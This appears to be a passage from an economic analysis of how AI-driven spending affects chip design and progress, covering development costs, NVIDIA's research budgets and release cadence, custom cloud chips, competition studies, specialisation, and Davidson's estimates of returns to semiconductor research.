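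Most chips probably cost less than this to design. ETNews describes the IBS figures as maximum costs. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that start-ups it worked with designed leading-edge 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* questions an IBS estimate of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, because at that price only two or three such chips would exist.

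The best AI processors cost far more to develop. Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA spent about $10 billion on research and development for Blackwell. That is more than the company's whole research budget in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, so the figure presumably covers several years of work on complete systems.

The table spreads both costs over two sales volumes. The larger volume is based on actual sales. By early 2025, the four biggest cloud companies had bought 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs, according to NBC Miami. That equals 1.8 million processors, because NVIDIA counts each processor as two GPUs. The manufacturing cost of $6,000 is an analysts' estimate reported in Club386's *Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPU is a snip at between $30k and $40k*.

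| Development cost | Chips sold | Development cost per chip | Including manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $725 million | 100,000 | $7,250 | $13,250 |
| $725 million | 1.8 million | $400 | $6,400 |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | $100,000 | $106,000 |
| $10 billion | 1.8 million | $5,600 | $11,600 |

At a price of $35,000, those 1.8 million sales would bring in about $52 billion after manufacturing costs, five times what Blackwell cost to develop. A company that expected to sell only 100,000 chips at the same margin could not justify that development spending.

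The same arithmetic applies to each improvement within a chip. Say a better memory controller costs $500 million to develop and lets the seller charge $1,000 more per chip. It pays off only if the company sells more than 500,000 chips. As the market grows, more such improvements become profitable, but designers will usually have made the most valuable ones first.

### Evidence from medicine

Economists have measured the effect of market size on innovation most carefully for drugs. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, start from a model in which companies compete to develop the best drug for each disease. The winner earns a profit every year until a rival brings out something better:

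value of the best drug = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + new drugs per year)

Companies keep adding research until another dollar of it brings in exactly one dollar of expected value, which gives:

new drugs per year = (new drugs per dollar of research × yearly profit) − interest rate

Suppose $1 billion of research yields one new drug on average, the best drug earns $300 million a year in profit and the interest rate is 5 percent. Companies will then bring out 0.25 new drugs a year, or one every four years. If the market doubles and profit rises to $600 million, they will bring out 0.55 a year. Innovation grows at least as fast as the market in this model because each research dollar is as productive as the last. With diminishing returns, the response would be weaker.

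Good drugs also create large markets, so a correlation between sales and new drugs would not prove the theory. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby-boom generation, which expanded the market for drugs that middle-aged people use and shrank the market for young people's drugs, independently of medical science. A 1 percent increase in the potential market led to roughly 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. It also went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales.

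In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues later estimated a much weaker response, with a 10 percent larger market bringing only 2.5 percent more new drugs. Spending on AI accelerators grew about fivefold from 2023 to 2025. If chip designs responded to spending as drugs did in the earlier study, there would eventually be five times as many new designs. Under the later estimate, there would be about 50 percent more.

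The direction of the effect carries over to chips better than its size does. Both studies count new products, and doubling the number of chip designs would not double how fast the best chips improve. Teams can work on ten diseases at once, but each generation of chips builds on the one before and often can't be made until a new manufacturing process is ready. Acemoglu and Linn also compare drug categories with one another, so some of the effect could come from researchers moving from shrinking markets to growing ones. AI companies can likewise hire engineers who would have designed phone or gaming chips, which speeds up progress in accelerators but slows it down in other hardware.

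### Research budgets

NVIDIA's research spending has grown quickly during the boom, though nowhere near as quickly as its sales:

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 27% |
| January 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14% |
| January 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 10% |
| January 2026 | 215.9 | 18.5 | 9% |
| First half of the next fiscal year, to July 2026 | 177.8 | 13.4 | 8% |

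*Billions of dollars. The figures for fiscal years ending in 2024 to 2026 come from *NVIDIA Corporation*, an extract from the company's accounts, and the half-year figures from NVIDIA (2026).*

Between the fiscal years ending in January 2023 and January 2026, NVIDIA's revenue grew eightfold and its research spending grew 2.5-fold. Research spending had grown just as fast in the three years before that, from $2.8 billion to $7.3 billion, partly because the company bought Mellanox, which makes networking equipment. The boom therefore sustained the growth in research spending, which has clearly accelerated only recently. In the first half of the current fiscal year, research spending was 62 percent higher than a year earlier.

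Some of the additional money does not pay for more research. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* attributes the year-on-year rise in operating costs in the quarter that ended in January 2026 to higher pay and benefits as the company hired more people, and to computing and infrastructure. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* argues that more complex chips, shorter schedules and a shortage of engineers have made chip design a bottleneck. If a company doubles its research budget while the cost per engineer rises by 25 percent, it gets only 60 percent more engineering.

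NVIDIA's research isn't limited by money. In the quarter ending July 2026, the company spent $7.1 billion on research and returned $26 billion to shareholders. Another billion dollars of sales would probably add little to its research, unless managers took it as a sign that the market would stay larger for years.

Money may matter more to smaller rivals. AMD's research spending rose about 29 percent, from $5.0 billion in 2022 to $6.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports, but the increase also paid for work on PC and server processors. Broadcom, which helps Google and other companies design custom chips, raised its research spending from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. This was mostly because it had bought the software company VMware, so the total is a poor measure of how much more Broadcom spends on AI chips.

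### A new product every year

NVIDIA used to introduce a major data-centre design about every two years: Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. It now aims for yearly releases. Blackwell Ultra followed in 2025 and Rubin in 2026, and the company has announced plans up to Feynman in 2028. Huang said that cloud customers needed to know these plans because they were already designing expensive data centres for that period.

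More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. If chips improve by 40 percent a year, a company can sell one that is 40 percent better every year or one that is 96 percent better every two years. Buyers still get a one-time gain from a switch to yearly releases, because new technology reaches them sooner. The newest chip on sale is then half a year old on average instead of a year old, which at this pace makes it about 18 percent better.

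Some yearly releases are also more limited upgrades than a full new generation. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, gives 32 percent more performance per dollar than the previous year's GB200. Most of that gain comes from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

Rubin shows that suppliers and customers can adapt to the faster schedule. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and that the largest cloud companies had its systems running in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. NVIDIA warns investors that the risks include production delays, lower yields and customers putting off purchases.

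### Chips that customers design for themselves

AI spending has also turned NVIDIA's largest customers into chip designers, because they buy so many accelerators that designing their own can save money. Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 for an accelerator and could have its own equally fast chip made for $15,000. It would save $25,000 per chip and recover a $725 million design cost after 29,000 chips. If its own chip were only half as fast, the company would need two, at a total of $30,000, to replace one accelerator. It would then break even after 145,000 chips, or more if the extra power and networking are included. The four largest cloud companies had bought an average of 450,000 Blackwell processors each by early 2025, so even a mediocre chip of their own could be worthwhile.

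Google has gone furthest with its own chips. It uses its TPUs for its own services and rents them to cloud customers, and Google and Broadcom have recently begun to sell them to other companies. Anthropic's five-year leases for TPU-based computing, worth about $161 billion, are strong evidence that a leading developer finds TPUs competitive. Amazon also uses its Trainium chips for its own work and rents them out. Epoch AI's data imply that in 2025 Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 7 percent of world spending on accelerators and about 18 percent of the performance bought. The gap mostly reflects NVIDIA's profit margin.

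The other large buyers started later. Microsoft launched its second Maia accelerator in January 2026, and Meta initially built its MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements. OpenAI is developing an accelerator with Broadcom, and as of October 2025 the two companies planned to start installing it in the second half of 2026. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025), several cloud companies intend to use 2-nanometre processes by 2027, although each wafer reportedly costs $30,000.

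In-house chips fit the theory of market size well, because few of these companies would have paid to design their own chips when they needed only a few thousand accelerators. The chips have made computing cheaper for their owners, but most of the saving comes from no longer paying another company's profit margin, which can lower costs only once.

### Where Blackwell's gain came from

The move from Hopper to Blackwell is a good case for separating the sources of improvement, because NVIDIA changed several things at once while staying on nearly the same manufacturing process. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the smallest format in which it does floating-point arithmetic. A Blackwell processor in the GB200 performs about 10,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The fivefold gain breaks down as follows:

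| Source of the gain in peak speed | Factor | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | 2 | Twice more at most |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 | Yes, at a higher manufacturing cost |
| Everything within each die, including the refined process | 1.25 | Yes, mostly when a new process arrives |
| Total | 5 | |

*A die is a single piece of silicon. Sparsity is left out.*

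Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and is about 2.5 times as fast at equal precision. NVIDIA's engineers achieved this speedup by fitting more transistors into one processor, not by getting more arithmetic out of each one. They also added circuits for number formats with fewer bits.

Lithography machines can print only a limited area at once, and NVIDIA's dies were already close to that limit. Blackwell gets around it by joining two dies with a link fast enough for them to work as one processor. NVIDIA had put two GPUs on one board as early as 2012, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that those GPUs communicated over a relatively slow connection.

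The second die also raises the cost of making the chip. The analysts cited by Club386 estimate that an H100 costs $3,320 to make and a Blackwell B200 costs $6,000, 1.8 times as much. Speed at equal precision therefore rose by about 40 percent per dollar of manufacturing cost. Epoch AI finds a larger gain of 76 percent per dollar of purchase price. If both sets of estimates are right, the remaining factor of about 1.26 came from a smaller markup. The cost figures are rough, but a sizeable part of the improvement buyers saw seems to have come from a change in pricing.

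Peak speed doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Blackwell has 192 gigabytes of memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. Both figures are about 2.4 times the H100's. The increase in memory speed roughly keeps pace with the processor, because Blackwell does five times as many operations per second but uses 4-bit numbers, half the size of the H100's 8-bit numbers, and so needs about 2.5 times as much data per second.

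The links between GPUs improved even more. NVIDIA doubled the speed of each GPU's connection to the others and increased the number of GPUs in one closely connected group from 8 to 72. This helps most with models too large for a single chip, and it accounts for much of the difference between the modest gain from a single Blackwell chip and the far larger gains NVIDIA reports for whole systems.

Rubin repeated only some of these gains. NVIDIA moved to a 3-nanometre process and, according to R&D World, fitted about 336 billion transistors into each GPU, 1.6 times as many as in Blackwell. Each GPU still has two large compute dies, and the standard rack still connects 72 GPUs, so the ninefold jump in group size has not happened again. AMD relies more on joining dies together. Its MI455X spreads 320 billion transistors over 12 logic dies. Designers can keep adding dies, memory and links for some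 time, but each addition uses scarce wafers and packaging. Only a denser process or a better circuit gives buyers more computing power without using more of either.

Chip designers have much less left to gain from changing number formats. Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, were also a one-time gain. Each first-generation core could do 64 multiplications and additions at once on small blocks of numbers, but once most of a chip's arithmetic runs in such units, little is left to move to them.

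### Does rivalry speed up progress?

Competition could push designers to improve their chips, or it could cut the profits that pay for research. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, tested this on PC processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95 percent of them. In their model, both companies set prices and research spending every quarter, and buyers decide whether to upgrade or wait. Goettler and Gordon chose the values for buyers' preferences and research productivity that best matched actual prices, market shares and rates of improvement, then removed AMD from the model.

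| | Research spending per quarter | Pace of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $0.83 billion | 1 |
| Intel alone | $1.67 billion | 1.04 |
| Best outcome for society | $6.67 billion | 1.45 |

*Pace relative to the market with both companies.*

In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel innovates 4.2 percent faster without AMD. Processors don't wear out, so a monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold. It has to make much better chips to persuade owners to upgrade, and it can charge more when they do. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a company as strong as Intel, innovation slowed by 16 percent because intense price competition made research less profitable.

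Buyers were still better off with AMD in the market, because prices would have been 50 percent higher without it. PC processors were doubling in speed every seven quarters at the time. At that pace, a 4.2 percent faster rate of progress would take about 24 years to make up for a 50 percent higher price, measured in computing per dollar.

The table also shows that progress responded weakly to research spending in this model. Without a competitor, Intel spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together, but innovated only 4 percent faster. That comparison exaggerates the weakness, because a company that lags behind can learn from the leader and so gets more from its research. But even in the best outcome for society, eight times the spending sped up innovation by 45 percent.

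The 4.2 percent result would probably not hold for AI accelerators. It depends on most sales being replacements, as 82 percent of PC purchases were in 2004. Goettler and Gordon find that two competitors innovate faster than a monopolist if enough new buyers enter the market, or if buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price. AI developers are still adding chips far faster than they retire them, and many will pay a high price for better performance, so competition probably speeds up innovation in this market.

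History after 2004 also gives some reason for doubt. Intel's mainstream desktop processors had at most four cores for about a decade while AMD was weak. AMD released an eight-core competitor in 2017, and Intel moved to six cores that autumn and eight the next year. The timing suggests that competition mattered, although Intel was also struggling with a new manufacturing process. More cores also don't make a processor faster at every task.

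NVIDIA could face much stronger price competition without cutting its research. In the quarter to July 2026, it had $96.2 billion of revenue and $24.1 billion of direct costs. If rivals forced it to halve its prices and it sold the same number of chips, it would still have about $24 billion after direct costs, more than enough to cover its $7.1 billion of research. Buyers would get twice as much computing per dollar, the same gain as about two years of progress at the pre-boom rate of 40 percent a year. After that, prices could fall only as fast as costs did.

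This hasn't happened yet. NVIDIA's gross margin was 75 percent that quarter, up from 72 percent a year earlier. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to threaten NVIDIA's lead. So far, competition has mainly benefited companies that can use their own chips or TPUs. Rivalry may also have encouraged NVIDIA's yearly releases, but surging demand gave it the same incentive, so the timing doesn't show whether rivalry contributed.

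### The cost of specialisation

AI spending funds chips that do AI's calculations well, and other users may lose out. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that computing used to benefit from one large feedback loop, in which everyone bought similar general-purpose processors and their combined spending paid for the next generation. When the users with the largest budgets switch to specialised chips, general-purpose processors lose some of that funding and improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch.

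Slower progress in ordinary processors also makes specialisation pay off sooner, because a company gains less by waiting for a better ordinary processor. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that when processors improved by 48 percent a year, a company had to make about 83,000 specialised chips to recover the design cost, even if those chips were 100 times as fast. At 8 percent a year, it needed only about 15,000.

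This can disadvantage other users of NVIDIA's chips. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs has doubled every 2.1 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of GPU, while 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.4 years. Researchers who simulate the climate or molecules have therefore gained much less from the same generations of chips.

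But AI spending also funds technology that everyone can use, such as new process nodes and advanced packaging. AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors too, and NVIDIA now makes its own, called Vera. So the boom has not only taken money away from general-purpose computing, at least in data centres. André DeHon, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, sees an advantage in slower general progress. He argues in Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?* that ever-smaller transistors encouraged brute-force solutions in place of cleverer designs. His colleague Ben Lee expects the new designs to be expensive.

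Specialisation also gives smaller returns the further it goes. Suppose matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, takes 90 percent of a program's running time. If a new chip does it ten times as fast, the whole program runs 5.3 times as fast, because the other 10 percent takes as long as before. Making matrix multiplication another ten times as fast brings the total to 9.2 times, and speeding it up further can never bring the total above 10.

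Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that researchers tend to adopt the ideas that suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but it worked well on a large scale only after they began using GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. If AI money now goes into chips for today's models, a better approach that needs different calculations could look slow and fail to attract funding.

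Today's chips don't commit developers to a single design, because matrix multiplication is useful for many kinds of model and GPUs remain programmable. Chipmakers also respond to research. For example, they added circuits for numbers stored in fewer bits once developers had learned to use them. A larger market can support more kinds of chip, too. In 2026, NVIDIA began full production of the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator for answering users quickly. But these products all serve kinds of AI that already have paying customers. An untested idea has none, so its supporters may have to prove its worth on hardware that suits it poorly.

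## How much progress extra chip research buys

AI spending has raised research budgets at some chip companies, and the effect on chip progress is usually estimated from history. Since 1970, price-performance has doubled roughly four to seven times for each doubling of cumulative chip research. That is a very high return, but it arrives slowly because a few years of higher spending add little to half a century of accumulated research.

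### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared progress in chips with the research behind it. They measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. They measured research by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip machinery from around the world. Companies such as IBM, Samsung and Toshiba also do research on other things, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of that research concerned semiconductors.

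They then divided this spending by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired. This removes the part of budget growth that only reflects higher pay. The result isn't a headcount, because laboratories also buy machines and materials.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace. Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Many theories of economic growth had assumed that the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. If that were true of chips, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

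Yet the same figures show high returns. An 18-fold increase in research is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling of research went with about five doublings of transistors. Few other fields have returns this high. Estimates in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of transistor counts takes about 15 percent more research than the one before. For productivity across the US economy, the next doubling takes about 11 times as much research as the last, and for corn yields at least 20 times as much.

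The result depends on whose research counts:

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Transistor doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Every company's budget weighted by the chip share of its patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and newer memory makers | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.5 |

*The last column divides 21.5 doublings of transistor counts by the number of doublings of research.*

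The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the research in the sample, so most of the increase in its research came from its growth into a large company.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to measuring innovation by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain. Their objection applies to Bloom et al.'s estimate for the whole economy, but not to their estimate for chips, which uses transistor counts.

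### The research equation

Economists describe this pattern with an equation for how research turns into progress:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the level of the technology, here price-performance.
- S is the amount of research done in a year.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for many people working in parallel. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and twice the research in a year yields twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 it yields only 1.4 times as much, because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
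- β (beta) measures diminishing returns. The larger it is, the more each improvement adds to the difficulty of the next.

To see what the equation implies over many years, multiply both sides by A^β. A little calculus then shows that A^β rises each year by αβ × S^λ. Adding up every year to date gives:

A^β = αβ × C, so A = (αβ × C)^(1/β)

C is cumulative research input, the sum of S^λ over all years so far. If C doubles, A is multiplied by 2^(1/β), which means that it doubles 1/β times. This number is the return to chip research, r:

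r = 1 ÷ β

With r = 5, doubling cumulative research cuts the price of computing by a factor of 32 (2^5). In terms of growth rates, price-performance grows r times as fast as cumulative research. If research has grown at a steady rate for a long time, yearly and cumulative research grow equally fast, so the yearly figures from Bloom and colleagues can also be used to estimate r.

### Davidson's estimates

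Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative research. All the rates are continuously compounded, which simplifies the arithmetic. A continuous rate of 28 percent equals growth of about 32 percent over a year.

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP/$ | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
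| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

*Continuous yearly rates. Small differences are due to rounding.*

Davidson measured research with the spending data collected by Bloom and colleagues, using the version that weights every company by its patents and includes machine makers. He adjusted it for inflation rather than for wages and extended it beyond 2015 by assuming it kept growing at its recent rate. The FLOP/$ figures in the first three rows come from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. Davidson read off its values for only three years, 1970, 2008 and 2018, so an error in the 2008 value would push one of the two shorter estimates up and the other down.

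The GPU estimate uses far more data, from the 470 GPUs that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu analysed for Epoch AI. Davidson's central value for today is 5.2. It would have been 6.2 if he had used only the GPUs popular with machine-learning researchers, whose price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. It would have been 4.4 if he had used only the best GPU available at each time, because price-performance then doubled every 2.95 years.

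A serious weakness of these estimates is that dividing one growth rate by another doesn't show that research caused the progress. Chips might have improved regardless of how much research was done, while a growing market paid for ever larger research departments, and the ratio would still have been about five. In medicine, economists could use the ageing of the population to separate cause from effect, but nobody has found anything comparable for chips.

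The slowdown after 2008 is some evidence that research drives progress, because the two slowed together. With r fixed at 7.1, the fall in research growth from 8.5 to 5.4 percent should have cut FLOP/$ growth from 61 to 38 percent. It fell to 23 percent instead, so slower research could explain about 60 percent of the slowdown. But this is a single episode, and something else must have made progress harder at the same time.

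### Why the effect takes years

Progress depends on the accumulated stock of research, which changes slowly. If yearly research has long grown at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year, the stock equals 20 years of research at the current level (1 ÷ 0.05). This year's research therefore adds 5 percent to the stock. With r = 5.2, FLOP/$ grows 5.2 times as fast as the stock, or 26 percent a year.

Now let yearly research start growing at 17 percent, Davidson's guess for a world in which governments and companies have recognised what advanced AI could be worth. After t years, measured in units of the starting year's research:

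yearly research = e^(0.17t)

stock = 20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) ÷ 0.17

After five years, yearly research has grown to 2.34 units and the stock to 27.9. The stock is then growing at 8.4 percent a year (2.34 ÷ 27.9), and FLOP/$ at about 44 percent. After ten years, the stock is growing at 11.8 percent and FLOP/$ at 61 percent. The stock grows as fast as yearly research, at 17 percent, only in the long run. FLOP/$ then grows at 88 percent, doubling about every nine months.

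A sudden budget increase works much faster. If yearly research doubles overnight and there is no parallel-work penalty, that research adds 10 percent to the stock instead of 5, and FLOP/$ growth jumps from 26 to 52 percent. If research then goes back to growing at 5 percent, the acceleration fades as the stock catches up.

| | FLOP/$ growth at once | After 5 years | After 10 years | FLOP/$ after 5 years | FLOP/$ after 10 years |
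|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research keeps growing at 5% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 1 | 1 |
| Growth rises to 17% | 26% | 44% | 61% | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Research doubles, then grows at 5% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2.8 | 5.6 |

*Continuous rates, with r = 5.2 and no parallel-work penalty. The last two columns compare the level of FLOP/$ with the first row.*

After five years, the sudden doubling has helped chip buyers far more than faster growth has, but after ten years the two paths are almost level. Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it includes only faster growth in spending, without an initial jump.

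The parallel-work penalty slows progress on both paths. At λ = 0.5, a sudden doubling of research raises FLOP/$ growth only to 37 percent. If research growth rises to 17 percent instead, FLOP/$ grows at 34 percent after five years and 44 percent after ten. The long-run rate is still 88 percent, because fitting the same history with a penalty requires a higher r, which offsets the penalty once research has grown steadily for long enough. The history of steady growth is therefore little help in estimating λ, even though λ greatly affects progress over the next ten years.

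### Research spending since 2022

Davidson based the 17 percent on earlier expansions of research. After inflation, US defence research grew 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Research had recently grown 17 percent a year at ASML and 19 percent at NVIDIA, but only 4 to 5 percent at TSMC. He said he would be surprised by a rate below 8 or above 35 percent for the whole industry.

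Industry-wide figures since then are patchy:

| Year | Chip companies' research spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $53.8 billion | TechInsights |
| 2020 | $68.4 billion | IC Insights |
| 2021 | $71.4 billion | IC Insights |
| 2022 | $80.5 billion | IC Insights forecast |
| 2023 | $98.8 billion | TechInsights |
| 2024 | about $103 billion | Calculated from the 20 largest companies |

*Not adjusted for inflation.*

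The TechInsights totals for 2012 and 2023 come from DIGITIMES's *TechInsights*. They cover chip designers, foundries and companies that both design and make chips, but leave out machine makers, packaging companies, universities and government laboratories. The 2020 figure comes from Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*, and the next two come from its *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021*. The later article gives growth of 13 percent for 2021, but the totals imply only about 4 percent, so either at least one of the figures is wrong or IC Insights had revised its data.

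TechSpot reports that the 20 largest companies spent nearly $99 billion on research in 2024, 17 percent more than the year before. According to Particle.news' *Samsung’s 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings*, they accounted for about 96 percent of the industry's research, which implies a total of about $103 billion, only 4 percent more than in 2023. But a 17 percent increase means these companies spent about $84 billion in 2023, or 85 percent of that year's total. Their share is unlikely to have jumped from 85 to 96 percent in one year, so TechInsights probably changed what it counts.

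From 2022 to 2024, the totals grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 12 percent a year. US consumer prices rose by about 7 percent in total over those two years, so growth after inflation was roughly 9 percent a year. Starting from 2021 instead gives about 7 percent. Research has therefore grown faster than the 5 percent in the example above, but only about half as fast as Davidson's 17 percent.

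There is no comparable total for 2025, but NVIDIA, AMD and Intel together spent $40.3 billion on R&D in their latest fiscal years, according to TrendForce (2026). This was about 12 percent more than the year before. The rise would have been larger if Intel had not cut its spending by nearly $3 billion, which offset about half of NVIDIA's increase. NVIDIA's spending has since grown faster, so industry growth may be higher in 2026.

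Research has also grown more slowly than the market. World chip sales rose 19.7 percent in 2024, to $630.5 billion, according to the US chip industry's trade association (SIA 2025). The slower growth in research fits the earlier finding that the companies that gained most from the boom had more revenue than they could usefully spend on research. In addition, much of the industry makes chips for phones, cars and other products whose markets have not boomed.

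### Does recent progress fit?

If research has grown at 9 percent after inflation since 2022, the research equation implies only a small acceleration so far. After three years, the stock is growing at 5.6 percent instead of 5, and FLOP/$ at 29 percent instead of 26, or 34 percent instead of 30 in ordinary yearly terms. Chips in 2025 would deliver about 5 percent more FLOP/$ than if research had kept growing at 5 percent. This overstates the gain, because the calculation assumes that research improves chips on sale in the same year, while a new design takes years to reach buyers.

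Epoch AI measured FLOP/$ growth of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, much faster than the 34 percent in this calculation. Additional research can't explain the gap, because even if research had grown at 17 percent a year since 2022, FLOP/$ would have been growing by only about 44 percent a year by 2025.

However, the chips used for AI were already improving faster than GPUs in general. With an r of 6.2, the value that fits machine-learning GPUs, the same calculation gives about 41 percent a year. That is within Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent and close to the 40 percent you get without the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Recent progress is consistent with the research equation, but also with a trend that ignores research spending. An acceleration of four percentage points is far too small to detect in three years of data.

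A longer period is a better test. If research keeps growing at 9 percent, chips in 2032 should provide about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar as they would if it grew at 5 percent, again assuming r = 5.2 and no parallel-work penalty. That would be a useful gain, but at the recent pace, the computing bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about as much in 15 months.

### Which research counts?

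Davidson's estimate treats all semiconductor research, about $70 billion in 2021, as one pool, although a better memory chip for cars does little for AI. He also considers counting only research aimed at AI chips, which was probably just a few billion dollars that year, or adding the rest of computing and electronics, which would bring the total to roughly $400 billion.

Counting only research on accelerators gives a much lower r. NVIDIA's research spending grew about 14 percent a year after inflation from 2005 to 2021. If the stock of research on accelerators grew at that rate, 28 percent annual growth in FLOP/$ implies an r of 2 instead of 5.2. Doubling yearly research would still double the rate of progress at first, but price-performance would eventually rise 4-fold (2^2) instead of 37-fold (2^5.2).

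Davidson replies that the right definition depends on the time horizon. Over a few years, designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, so research on AI chips matters most. Over decades, progress needs new materials and new ways of building circuits, which come from a much wider field. He therefore expects his model to underestimate progress in the short run and overestimate it in the long run. This seems right, and it fits the boom so far, in which AI money has reached accelerator designers much faster than the industry as a whole.

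### Transistors or computing per dollar?

The value of r also depends on what counts as progress. The table applies the same 5.4 percent growth in cumulative research to several measures:

| Measure of progress | Continuous growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per dollar, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 34.4% | 6.4 |
| FLOP/$, all GPUs | 28.2% | 5.2 |
| Transistor density, P100 to H100 | 23.1% | 4.3 |
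| Transistors per dollar, P100 to GB300 | 10.2% | 1.9 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 7.7% | 1.4 |

*The figures for NVIDIA's data-centre range come from Del Sozzo and colleagues and are not adjusted for inflation. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough.*

If chip progress is measured by the cost of transistors, the returns to research look much lower than Davidson's 5.2. The argument for using FLOP/$ instead is that buyers want computing, and research on architecture and number formats provides it just as research on transistors does. A measure that excluded these gains would miss most of what chip designers do.

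But some of the gains in FLOP/$, such as those from shorter number formats and specialised circuits, are largely one-time. Davidson points out that long-run progress in software always consists of many one-time gains, and the same applies to chips. If new gains stop turning up, r for FLOP/$ should fall gradually towards the values for transistors and memory.

### Scarce engineers and duplicated work

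Doubling a research budget can buy less than twice as much research. If higher pay meant that the doubled budget bought only 60 percent more engineering, as in the earlier example, FLOP/$ growth would rise from 26 percent to about 42 percent instead of 52 percent.

Wages also affect the historical estimates. Bloom and colleagues adjust for the pay of graduates in general. If chip engineers' pay rose faster than other graduates' pay, the amount of research grew less than 18-fold, and each unit of research achieved more than the estimate suggests. The economists reply that their method already handles part of the problem, since less talented recruits earn less and therefore add less to the measured amount of research. They also got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of graduate pay. The long-run estimate is therefore fairly secure, but companies still face the short-run problem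 of hiring scarce engineers.

Duplicated work is a separate problem because it reduces progress even when researchers' pay stays the same. Bloom and colleagues leave it out of their main estimate, partly because there is no agreement on the size of λ. They also expect less loss from duplication when research expands gradually, since teams have time to find different problems. The AI boom is less gradual than the growth they studied, so the loss is probably larger.

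The size of the penalty makes a large difference. Bloom and colleagues also test λ = 0.75, at which doubling research would raise FLOP/$ growth from 26 to about 44 percent. At λ = 0.2, doubling research would raise growth only to about 30 percent, and even eight times as much research would make progress only about 50 percent faster. An industry with many separate problems can probably do better than the λ = 0.2 case, but any penalty would keep growth below 52 percent immediately after research doubled.

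### Help from outside the industry

Some improvements in chips come from outside chip research, for example from university physics or materials science. Bloom and colleagues found that chip research has become less productive even with this outside help. That help would make chip research look more productive than it is, so the true decline must be steeper than the one they measured.

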